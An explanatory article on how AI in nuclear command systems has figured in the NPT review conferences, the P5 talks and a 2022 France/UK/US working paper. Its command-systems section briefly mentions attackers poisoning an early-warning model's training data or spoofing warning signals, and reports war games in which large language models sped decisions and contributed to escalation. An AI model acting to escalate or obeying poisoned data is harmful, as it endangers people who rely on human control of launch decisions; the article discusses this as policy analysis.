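# Artificial intelligence and emerging technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty review process and the P5 process

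## The treaty, its review meetings and nuclear command systems

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on which states may have nuclear weapons and what the states that have them owe the rest. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Roughly every five years, the parties meet in a Review Conference, where they argue over how well each has kept its promises and try to agree on next steps. At recent meetings, some parties have raised the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send out its orders. The treaty does not mention this use of AI. The president of the 2026 conference included a line about it in his first draft but not in his last, and the conference closed without an agreed document.

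### The exchange of promises

The United Nations' text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has eleven articles and rests on a distinction between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because each built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the legal effect remains in dispute, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still includes it in its count of 191 parties. Four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons therefore take no part in what the parties agree.

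The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them (Article I). The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire them (Article II) and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material (Article III). In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get access to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (Article IV) and a promise of disarmament (Article VI). Diplomats call disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use the treaty's three pillars.

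Article VI is a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to stop the nuclear arms race at an early date and bring about nuclear disarmament. The parties must also negotiate "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would cover conventional arms too. Inspectors can check the commitments of the non-nuclear states by visiting reactors and accounting for their fuel. They have no similar way to check good faith, and Article VI sets no deadline or number of warheads and creates no body to judge whether a party has complied.

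Lawyers and governments therefore disagree about how much Article VI demands. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal study, treats the exact scope of its obligations as uncertain. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. Many parties cited that opinion at a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024). Some insisted that the duty to negotiate is unconditional. Others wanted disarmament to proceed step by step, with undiminished security for all, as part of general and complete disarmament. The difference matters a good deal when relations among the five are bad, because on the step-by-step view bad relations are a reason to go slowly.

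### How a review cycle works

Article VIII.3 required a review conference five years after the treaty entered into force, and it lets a majority of parties call further ones at five-year intervals. They have done so ever since, though the pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022. Under a 1995 decision, a Preparatory Committee open to all parties meets in each of the three years before a conference. For the 2026 conference, it met in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025, for about two weeks each time. These sessions settle the conference's agenda, rules and officers. The parties also hope to agree on substantive recommendations, but according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they did not do so at any of the three sessions in this cycle.

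A Review Conference lasts four weeks. After a general debate, the work moves into three Main Committees. Main Committee I handles disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none). Main Committee II handles inspections and regional questions, and Main Committee III handles peaceful uses. According to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), a briefing from an Indian defence institute, the committee chairs then draft reports on their discussions, and the conference president uses these to assemble a final document.

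In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a "Draft Zero" on 6 May, midway through the second week and before the committees had finished. Delegates in 2022 saw no comparable text until the final week, as Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Clock Ticks Down*. The chair of a working group on the review process had recommended in 2023 that a draft be circulated early so that delegations would have time to study it. The president revised Draft Zero in stages, ending with Rev.4.

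The parties have consistently sought consensus on an outcome document, as the United Nations (2026) notes, and MP-IDSA describes the result as an effective veto for every state. However, the conference's draft rules of procedure, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, do allow a vote on matters of substance. Delegates must first exhaust every effort at consensus, and the president must then defer the vote for 48 hours and try again. A decision then needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include at least half the participating states plus one. The parties have an obvious reason not to vote, since the non-nuclear-weapon states could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states but would then have a disarmament plan that the only states able to carry it out had rejected.

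This practice has produced agreement about half the time. Conferences adopted final documents in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, and the 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to draft language connected with its war in Ukraine. The 2026 conference also failed, so the 2010 action plan remains the last substantive outcome. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, reminded reporters after the 2026 session that the treaty's legal obligations stay in force despite the failure.

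### From working paper to draft outcome document

Proposals to the review process are made in documents that differ greatly in weight. Working papers carry the least weight. Any party or group of parties may submit one, and it binds nobody. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2024) lists 44 for that session, including a Chinese paper on no-first-use of nuclear weapons and a French one on nuclear energy and net zero. A state may also submit a national report on how it carries out its commitments.

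The Stockholm Initiative, a group of fourteen non-nuclear-weapon states that includes several US allies, is one of the sponsors of the proposal that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its working papers, including *Stepping up efforts* (2024), had for some years recommended a dialogue on how emerging technologies affect nuclear risk. Two months after that paper, delegates met in Geneva, and the chair, Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, summarized their discussion. He redrafted the summary after consulting the regional groups and taking written comments. The redrafted version records that "some States parties" support further work by the five nuclear-weapon states to keep AI and offensive cyber capabilities from multiplying nuclear risks.

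The word "some" indicates that the point about AI had more than one supporter but not many, since summaries of this kind grade support from "one State party" through "some" and "many" to plain "States parties". The point has little standing beyond that, because the NPT Preparatory Committee's document opens with a warning from the chair that it is not agreed language. No session has adopted a chair's summary by consensus since 2002, according to Kuramitsu (2024), in *Meeting Works to Keep NPT Goals Alive*, and chairs now normally issue them as working papers on their own authority. In 2023 Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, refused even to let the chair's summary appear among the working papers, and in 2024 Russia obtained a footnote stating that the summary represented only the chair's views and should not serve as a basis for future work.

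In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament made a more precise request in *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025). It asked the five nuclear-weapon states to commit or recommit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, not to interfere with one another's command systems, and to discuss these issues in the P5 process, their own regular talks. The 2025 session then ended with a procedural report and no recommendations (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*, 2026), so the proposal did not go forward to the conference in any agreed text.

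The president's Draft Zero nevertheless called for the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The call cannot be credited to the Stockholm Initiative alone, because other states had made similar proposals. It was no longer in the text by Rev.4.

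Adoption would not have made the text law. Changing the treaty requires an amendment under Article VIII, which must be approved by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and then ratified. An outcome document does not go through that procedure and is a political commitment. Such commitments can still matter for decades. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and other parties still cite it at every meeting a quarter of a century later. A government that is unsure it will always want to keep a promise therefore has good reason to watch what goes into these texts.

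### Inside a nuclear command system

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems comprise the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. Governments keep the details secret and define NC3 differently. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the term in China refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition covers whole infrastructures, from situational awareness to the management of forces. All NC3 systems serve to warn leaders in time and let them carry out their nuclear plans.

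In a simplified nuclear command system, an infrared satellite picks up heat that could be a missile's engine, and a ground radar may later pick up the missile itself. Computers combine these signals with other intelligence into one picture, a step known as data fusion. Duty officers then assess whether this is an attack and how sure they are. Senior commanders advise the leader on what seems to be happening and what the options are, and the leader decides whether to launch. A launch order goes out over protected channels to crews who check that it is genuine. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so the leader may have only minutes to think.

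AI could enter at nearly every point in this sequence. Su and colleagues group the existing and potential uses under strategic warning, decision support and targeting. An AI model might detect a launch in satellite data, combine the signals, estimate the probability that the attack is real, or draw up the options that commanders put before the leader. There is a serious case for these uses, because software that sorts large volumes of data faster than people can might detect an attack sooner and leave the leader more time.

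An AI early-warning system might also detect an attack that is not there. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Oko was not AI in the present sense, so the episode is evidence about automation in general and about the value of a sceptical officer. Machine learning adds other difficulties. There have been few nuclear crises, so a model would have little real data from which to learn what one looks like. Its reasoning is also hard to inspect, which is a problem for an officer who has to decide within minutes whether to believe it. Su and colleagues add that fear of the opposite error, failing to detect a stealthy strike, can push a state to automate further and faster.

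Faster software may not give leaders more time to decide. If a state believes that its adversary's AI can find and destroy its missiles, it may launch on warning, before the first explosion confirms that an attack is real. Both sides would then have less time, even with better sensors. Several studies and war games have also found that large language models can speed up decisions and contribute to escalation, though using a model in a war game differs from using one in an actual command system.

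The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament warns that a cyber intruder could falsify warning signals and so persuade leaders that an attack is imminent. An attacker might instead corrupt a model's training data, which would be harder to detect because the model is opaque. Attacks on satellites could blind the system or cut its communications during a crisis.

Efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have centred on keeping a "human in the loop", according to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from the US Defense Department, which in 2012 applied the phrase to weapons that cannot engage a specific target until a human operator has selected it and authorised the attack. A human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can intervene to stop it, but the machine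 does not need approval to proceed. Neither phrase has an agreed definition for nuclear weapons, so a state that promises human control may mean either arrangement.

Even the stricter phrase leaves a lot open. A president might have sole authority to order a launch, but receive the warning, the confidence estimate and the list of options from software that nobody in the room can question. A human would be in the loop at the moment of decision, but how much that human controlled would depend on the earlier steps.

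### Risk reduction and disarmament

Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions is part of what diplomats call strategic risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear war less likely without necessarily reducing the number of weapons. Disarmament reduces the number of weapons and eventually eliminates them. A state can do one without the other. It could leave every launch decision to humans while doubling its arsenal, or scrap half its warheads while relying on a faulty warning system for the rest.

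In *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a paper for the NPT Preparatory Committee, seventeen states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, set out the usual risk reduction measures. These include crisis-proof communication lines, notifications and data exchange, contact between militaries, and procedures that give leaders more time to decide. The states based these measures on the treaty's preamble, which opens with the devastation of nuclear war and the need to avert it. They also described risk reduction as neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it. In 2024 many states had said that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, and many had added that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would remove all nuclear risk.

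Risk reduction and disarmament can overlap in practice. Taking missiles off alert or withdrawing them from deployment lowers the danger of a hasty launch and may also be a step towards eliminating them. Rules on AI are easier to classify as risk reduction, since they need not remove any warheads. The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament acknowledged this in the paper that asked for human control, writing that managing emerging technologies does not directly implement Article VI but can play a supportive role.

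## The talks among the five nuclear-weapon states

The Stockholm Initiative wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to take up AI in the P5 process, their regular talks about their responsibilities under the NPT. The states are called the P5 because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The talks are private, informal and run by consensus. They have continued despite the breakdown of most other contact between Russian and Western nuclear officials, but they have produced little that outsiders can check, and their communiqués do not mention AI.

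### A British proposal of 2008

Primary documents indicate that the P5 process began in 2009. Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, proposed it on 5 February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, and the five states first met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. Their Paris communiqué of December 2021, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, puts the establishment of the process twelve years earlier, which also gives 2009. Other accounts differ. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* dates the process from 2007, while Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, places its launch around the successful Review Conference of 2010 (Countryman (2025), in *The Potential of the P5 Process*). The later date may reflect the fact that regular conferences began only in 2011.

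Browne offered to host a technical conference at which the five states' nuclear laboratories would work on how to verify disarmament. By the London meeting, the agenda had widened to include doctrine, transparency and nuclear accidents, and most participants were policy officials. According to *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, the timing mattered because the 2005 Review Conference had failed. The five hoped to avoid a second failure in 2010 by convincing other parties to the treaty that they took their obligations seriously. Those parties have been asking ever since what they have received from the process.

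### How the talks work

One of the five states coordinates the process and convenes the meetings, usually for about a year. The most senior regular participants are the "principals", officials at the level of a US undersecretary of state or a deputy foreign minister. Before 2022 they met at formal conferences and alongside meetings of the NPT Preparatory Committees and the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Ambassadors met in Geneva, and experts met in groups on single topics. In 2020 these groups covered five topics: the glossary of nuclear terms, doctrines, a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, peaceful uses, and the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia.

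A coordinator cannot impose an agenda. Countryman complains that the five have long used disputes over timing, venue, topics and rank as an excuse to avoid more intensive talks. France did not host the conference it had announced for 2017, and Russia did not convene one in 2018, though lower-level meetings continued.

| Date | Coordinator | Meeting | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | United Kingdom | London | First conference; joint statement reaffirming Article VI |
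| June–July 2011 | France | Paris | Working group on a glossary |
| June 2012 | United States | Washington | Work plan for the glossary, under Chinese leadership |
| April 2013 | Russia | Geneva | Further work on a common form for national reports |
| April 2014 | China | Beijing | National reports presented to one another |
| February 2015 | United Kingdom | London | First briefing of non-nuclear-weapon states at a conference |
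| September 2016 | United States | Washington | Joint statement on the nuclear test ban treaty |
| January 2019 | China | Beijing | First formal workplan, with five points |
| February 2020 | United Kingdom | London | Decision to continue talks on doctrine and risk |
| December 2021 | France | Paris | Second edition of the glossary endorsed |
| February and July 2024 | Russia | Riyadh and Geneva | Working-level meetings |
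| December 2024 | China | Dubai | Expert discussion of doctrines |
| September–December 2025 | United Kingdom | Two meetings | Exchanges on doctrines and risk |

Other states learn about the talks in several ways. The coordinator has sometimes briefed the Conference on Disarmament, as China did in 2019, the United Kingdom in 2020 and France in 2021. Since 2015 the five have also briefed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Japan and Germany. Each of the five submits a national report, and in 2013 they agreed on a common framework for these reports.

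The briefings mostly list topics and restate shared positions, so other governments cannot tell where the five disagree. When researchers suggested in 2019 that the five explain their disagreements, officials dismissed the idea as unrealistic because they feared embarrassing one another. In response, Hoell and Persbo proposed a neutrally worded joint paper in 2020, since each state could object to particular language during drafting.

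### What the five have agreed

The glossary is the longest-running project. Russian and American negotiators had learned from their bilateral treaties that they could read the same term differently, and the glossary was meant to narrow such gaps among all five states. The first edition appeared in 2015. Critics noted that it borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary related to disarmament. An official from one of the five told Hoell and Persbo that this criticism missed the point, because five governments had reaffirmed the old definitions by accepting them. The official called the work the "nuts and bolts" of disarmament. That argument is reasonable, but the five have not opened the disarmament negotiations in which they would need the definitions.

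The doctrine talks work more like a seminar. Before a meeting in New York in October 2019, the five states exchanged their published doctrines. At the meeting, they made short statements and then asked one another questions. A follow-up planned for that November was postponed to January 2020 because one member's experts were unavailable, and it had still not taken place by July.

In December 2021 the five completed a joint working paper on strategic risk reduction for the coming Review Conference. Tianjiao Jiang, who sets out China's perspective in the expert commentaries collected in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), describes the paper as a menu of steps. Such a menu does not oblige the five to take any of them. Jiang considers political statements of restraint and reassurance the most urgent steps. In the Paris communiqué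 of the same month, the five accepted a responsibility to work together to lower the risk of nuclear conflict and called this work complementary to the NPT's goals. They also counted their doctrine talks as "a tangible risk reduction measure" in themselves.

The best-known product of the process is the leaders' statement of 3 January 2022, which affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in the 1980s, but the five had never endorsed it together. According to Countryman, each of them insisted on adding text that diluted it. The statement also says that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. It repeats that none of the five targets its weapons at any state, and it quotes Article VI.

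In the statement, the leaders said that each of the five states intends to maintain and strengthen its "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". This bears on command systems because a launch caused by faulty warning software would arguably be an unintended use. But the leaders did not mention software, and they left the choice of measures to each government.

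Non-nuclear-weapon states welcomed the statement, some more warmly than others. The Stockholm Initiative found it encouraging and asked for concrete disarmament measures to follow. The New Agenda Coalition, six states that press the five for faster disarmament, called the statement a necessary effort to stabilise relations, but objected to the five's pledge to create a security environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament", which it read as making a legal duty conditional. It also warned that risk reduction without a direct link to elimination feeds an illusion that the world can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely.

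### Meetings since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders' statement, and contact between senior officials nearly stopped. When Countryman wrote in March 2025, the principals had not met since December 2021. Officials two levels lower had continued to meet, though less often, and had discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction.

Russia coordinated the P5 process in 2023 and 2024 and convened working-level meetings in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July, during the NPT Preparatory Committee. Its press releases list the participants and the place but not the subjects discussed. China then took the chair and brought together experts from the five states in Dubai on 4 December 2024. According to the Chinese press release, which mentions no other agreement, the experts candidly discussed nuclear doctrines and agreed that the discussion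 was a timely way to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

The United Kingdom took over in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of that year. Its national report mentions "substantive exchanges" on doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it. Sahil Shah, who wrote on the United Kingdom for the collection by Dall’Arche and colleagues, is less positive. According to Shah, the five had mostly discussed the causes of strategic risk, on which they are unlikely to agree. They had also mostly given formal presentations on doctrine, which do not show whether one government has misread another's posture. Russia, and China to a lesser extent, had resisted new measures, though both had recently become willing to discuss particular tools.

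Expectations for the 2026 Review Conference were low. The five traditionally issue a joint statement beforehand, but Countryman, another contributor to the collection, doubted they could agree even to repeat the sentence about nuclear war. During the conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued statements of their own.

The P5 process continued. British Pugwash's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) summarises a meeting in the British Parliament on 29 June 2026, where participants praised the United Kingdom's work on risk reduction as chair. Alice Spilman, of the London think tank BASIC, urged the United Kingdom to continue that work with France, the incoming chair. In November, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported further consultations.

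### Whether AI has been on the agenda

The conference statements from 2009 to 2021, the briefings to the Conference on Disarmament and the leaders' statement of 2022 do not mention AI or emerging technology. This omission is unsurprising for the early years but more significant since 2022, because by then France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in a joint paper to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement in November 2024. China chaired the Dubai meeting less than three weeks later, but the Chinese press release mentions only doctrines. The British national report does not list AI among the subjects of the 2025 meetings either.

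None of these texts records any of the five states proposing AI as a topic or declining to discuss it. Outsiders have proposed it. Countryman listed AI in nuclear command among his subjects for the British chair. He wanted all five to accept the principle in the Biden–Xi statement and then put it into practice. The Stockholm Initiative made its own request a month later.

Shah offers the most detailed plan. He describes the lack of structured P5 engagement on AI as a growing gap, and proposes that the five states bring technologists into their delegations and perhaps set up a working group. Among other tasks, the group would work on minimum standards for "meaningful human control over relevant systems". He also argues that many of the technical tools for managing these risks already exist, so governments could adopt them without waiting for broad political agreement.

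The five states may still have discussed AI in private. Emmanuelle Maitre, who wrote on France for the same collection, argues that most of the work has to stay confidential if members are to speak openly. A discussion of doctrine or risk could easily touch on warning systems without being mentioned in a press release. But such an informal exchange would fall well short of what Shah and the Stockholm Initiative want.

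Several things could explain why AI has not become a separate topic, though none amounts to a refusal to discuss it. Under the consensus rule, any one of the five can keep it off the agenda. The United Kingdom has been cautious about expanding the agenda while Russia is at war in Ukraine, according to Shah, and Russia has resisted any additional measures. China supports international rules on military AI but, in Jiang's account, regards the technology as outside the scope of the NPT, despite its effect on nuclear risk.

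Non-government experts from the five countries have gone further. The Normandy P5 Initiative, an unofficial series of meetings, held a session on AI in nuclear command in December 2023 and an online roundtable on the subject in June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). At such meetings, experts can try out language that officials are not ready to discuss. Shah warns, however, that the five states should not assume the results reach the officials who need them, and he proposes regular briefings.

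### The US proposal for strategic stability talks

In 2026 the United States called for larger-scale talks among the five. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February without a successor. At the Review Conference, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw criticised China's nuclear build-up and accused it of conducting a prohibited nuclear test in 2020. He argued that Article VI binds all five nuclear-weapon states, which was why the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. (Strategic stability usually means that no side has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons.) The talks would cover transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

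American allies backed the idea. In April the G7 encouraged the US pursuit of "multilateral strategic stability", and at the conference Canada called the proposal historic. On 21 May France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in urging all nuclear-weapon states to take part.

China refused, and its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference on 29 April that it had no interest in the talks. He said "a certain country" was trying to shift onto others the "special and primary responsibilities" it has as the holder of the largest arsenal. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, take him to mean the United States. China also objected to a paragraph in the first revision of the draft outcome document that called on the five to "multilateralize" future arms control frameworks. The Arms Control Association attributed the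 objection partly to the absence of China's preferred approach, a no-first-use treaty among the five.

Yeaw is right that Article VI makes no exception for smaller arsenals. Sun's complaint also has some merit, because the United States was asking China to talk after letting its own treaty with Russia lapse. China had also refused in 2020, when it repeatedly dismissed President Trump's idea of three-way arms control with Russia and the United States.

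Russia's position is less clear. At the conference it joined China in expressing regret that the United States had not taken up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and it asked the United States to respect the old limits for one more year. After the conference, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for a substantive and equitable strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking". Yet Russia does not object to wider negotiations in principle, since it has long wanted France and the United Kingdom included in any further cuts. According to Countryman, those two states and China are reluctant to join such negotiations until the two largest arsenals shrink further. France and the United Kingdom have therefore endorsed talks on stability without necessarily accepting limits on their own weapons.

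The Arms Control Association could not see how the American proposal differed from the P5 process, which would have the same participants. Pressed at a congressional hearing on 25 March on whether Washington had sought direct talks with Russia or China, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said only that it planned to engage through the P5 process. Writing two days later, Countryman found no specific American proposal for how to structure negotiations.

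Any difference between the proposed talks and the P5 process would lie in their purpose. Shah points out that the P5 process is a consultative forum and was never designed for negotiation. Yeaw, however, spoke of arms control, and the three-state statement of 21 May asked participants to "adopt concrete risk reduction measures", which goes beyond explaining doctrines to one another. The Arms Control Association argues that the plan concerns ways to keep deterrence from failing and would not in itself control or reduce arms. Shah adds that a five-way format in effect postpones formal limits between the United States and Russia indefinitely, which gives the Chinese and Russian suspicions some basis. China seems to see a difference too, since Countryman reports that it treats its part in the P5 process as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with Washington.

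Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin were due to meet in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) argued that clear instructions to start expert dialogues would be a significant outcome. In December the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries are to hold such discussions. China and Russia have thus agreed to discuss part of what the United States wanted, though in a group without France and the United Kingdom.

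### A private channel or a cartel

Supporters defend the P5 process mainly by pointing out that it still exists. According to Countryman, Russian and Western officials who work on nuclear policy have had no other meaningful contact since 2022. Some of those who attend the lower-level meetings consider them more substantive than the senior ones they replaced. Officials from all five states told Hoell and Persbo that the doctrine talks were of "immense value" because they could ask directly about things they did not understand. One diplomat from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose members have no nuclear weapons, called that work "irreplaceably important". If a government has misread a rival's doctrine, a private explanation could matter a great deal in a crisis.

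Nearly all the evidence that the talks clear up misunderstandings comes from the people who attend them. At the London conference in 2020, Hoell and Persbo asked the five states for specific examples, and the five declined to give any. The two researchers then recommended that the five submit three examples in writing to the next Review Conference, which would have been a modest test and need not have embarrassed anybody. The refusal is more damaging because Hoell and Persbo's study is otherwise sympathetic to the process.

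The criticism that the process achieves little is easier to support. In 2016 the five affirmed that they never intended to engage in a nuclear arms race. A decade later SIPRI found that active stockpiles had grown during 2025 and that all nuclear-armed states were modernising. A consultative forum could hardly have prevented that alone, and the war in Ukraine accounts for some of the lost years. But the formal conferences had already lapsed in 2017 and 2018, when relations deteriorated. Countryman, who wants the process to succeed, saw "virtually no visible accomplishments" in recent years.

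Browne came to share the harsher view that the process protects its members. He said in 2014 that Britain had intended to create a force for "progressive dynamism" but had inadvertently created a cartel. Officials from the five reject this, pointing out that they began briefing the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative when its members asked. They add that the British coordinator tried to arrange a meeting with the New Agenda Coalition in 2019–20, but one of the coalition's members postponed it three times. The non-nuclear-weapon states' complaint about secrecy is therefore somewhat exaggerated, but their complaint that they have no influence over what the five discuss still stands.

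Events at the 2026 conference lend the word "cartel" some support. The nuclear-weapon states could not agree on talks among themselves, but Flatoff and Kimball, who work for the Arms Control Association and favour faster disarmament, report that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" elements of the draft that would have committed them to specific action. The final draft called instead for "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect", a phrase that closely follows the leaders' statement of 2022. Flatoff and Kimball do not say whether the five coordinated this through the P5 process or found at the conference that they had the same objections.

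## The "responsible practices" paper of France, the United Kingdom and the United States

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70) is a working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five nuclear-weapon states, set out how they think a state with nuclear weapons should behave. It is dated 29 July 2022, three days before that year's Review Conference opened. The paper is three pages long and has eight paragraphs, two of which contain a total of fourteen numbered items. In one item, the three states promise human control over nuclear decisions, which the European Union was still citing as a commitment in 2026. Most of the other items restate policies that the three states already had.

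### Old policies and a few offers

In the first paragraph, the three states reaffirm the leaders' statement of January 2022 and describe their practices as consistent with Article VI. They accept a "special charge" to work for conditions that would allow nuclear weapons to be eliminated. The New Agenda Coalition had objected to similar wording in the leaders' statement. Paragraph 2 covers disarmament and arms control, and paragraphs 3 to 5 cover risk reduction. The last three paragraphs cover the treaty as a whole, civil nuclear energy and the help the three states want from others.

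| Paragraph | What the three states wrote | Standing | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Support cuts in global stockpiles through reciprocal, verifiable agreements | Aspiration, related to Article VI | Yes, once there is an agreement |
| 2(ii) | No nuclear test explosions | Restated policy | Largely, through seismic and other monitoring |
| 2(ii) | Bring the test ban treaty into force | Aspiration | Yes, ratifications are public |
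| 2(iii) | No fissile material for weapons, and a treaty to ban it | Restated policy and aspiration | Partly |
| 2(iv) | Security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states | Restated policy | The wording, but not whether a state would honour it |
| 4 | Consider nuclear use only in extreme self-defence and within the UN Charter | Restated doctrine and existing legal duty | Only after the event |
| 5(iii) | Publish policy, doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans | Restated policy | Yes |
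| 5(iv) | Target no state's territory | Restated policy | No |
| 5(v) | Give leaders enough time to decide in a crisis | Restated policy | No |
| 5(vi) | Keep weapons safe, secure and under control | Restated policy | Only if something goes wrong |
| 5(vii) | Maintain human control and involvement | Restated policy | No |
| 5(viii) | Work towards secure channels among the five capitals | Offer | Yes, if governments announce them |
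| 5(ix) | Promote research on verifying disarmament | Continuing work | Largely |
| 7 | Prevent proliferation and help others with civil nuclear energy | Existing duties under Articles I and IV | Partly, through international inspectors |

Little in the paper was new. Six of the fourteen numbered items contain the word "continue", and two more say that the three states "maintain" something. The states introduce even their promise of human control as "consistent with long-standing policy". The closest things to new undertakings are offers to help identify risk reduction measures that the conference could endorse and to work on communication channels, which the states call a "modest step".

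Restating a policy can still be useful because other governments can quote a joint text back to its sponsors. In this one, the three states conceded that risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations". But a later government can reverse a policy. In 2022 the United States was committed to bringing the test ban treaty into force. Tariq Rauf (2026), a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a harsh critic of all five nuclear-weapon states, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that by 2026 the US government had publicly questioned the treaty's value. He adds that there were credible reports that Washington might stop funding the organisation that monitors for tests.

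Outsiders can readily check whether a government has published its doctrine and budget, but the promise of transparency does not mention warhead numbers, which many other states most want to know. The promise on testing is harder to check. Monitoring stations would detect a sizeable explosion, but the three states promised "zero-yield" restraint, which also rules out explosions too small to detect reliably. That is one reason the American accusation that China has carried out very low-yield tests, which China denies, is so hard to settle. The moratorium on fissile material covers only production for weapons, so an analyst who saw a plant enriching uranium would still need to know what the uranium was for.

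The items about command systems are the hardest to check. Nobody outside a government can see whether a missile's computer holds a target, how many minutes a president would have to decide, or which steps between a sensor and a launch order involve a person. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary could use the details to plan an attack. But it means other states have to take the promise of human control on trust, and the three states did not define the terms of that promise.

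### Why three states and not five

Russia could hardly have signed the paper, because in the first paragraph the three states condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and tell it to recommit to the leaders' statement it had endorsed seven months earlier.

The three states did not criticise China in the paper or explain its absence. Parts of it would have been difficult for Beijing to accept. The three states urged others to publish their modernisation plans and to stop producing fissile material for weapons, while China was expanding its arsenal and disclosing little about it. They also left open the first use of nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, whereas China has long promised never to use them first. China may simply not have wanted to join three NATO allies in a paper that condemned Russia. These reasons are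 inferences from the text and Chinese policy, and there may have been others.

In the paper, the three states call themselves "responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and call Russia's rhetoric and behaviour "irresponsible and dangerous". In a joint ministerial statement on 1 August, the UK, US and France (2022) repeated the criticism and presented the working paper as a description of responsible practice. They added that all parties, with or without nuclear weapons, have a duty to show "responsible behavior and restraint".

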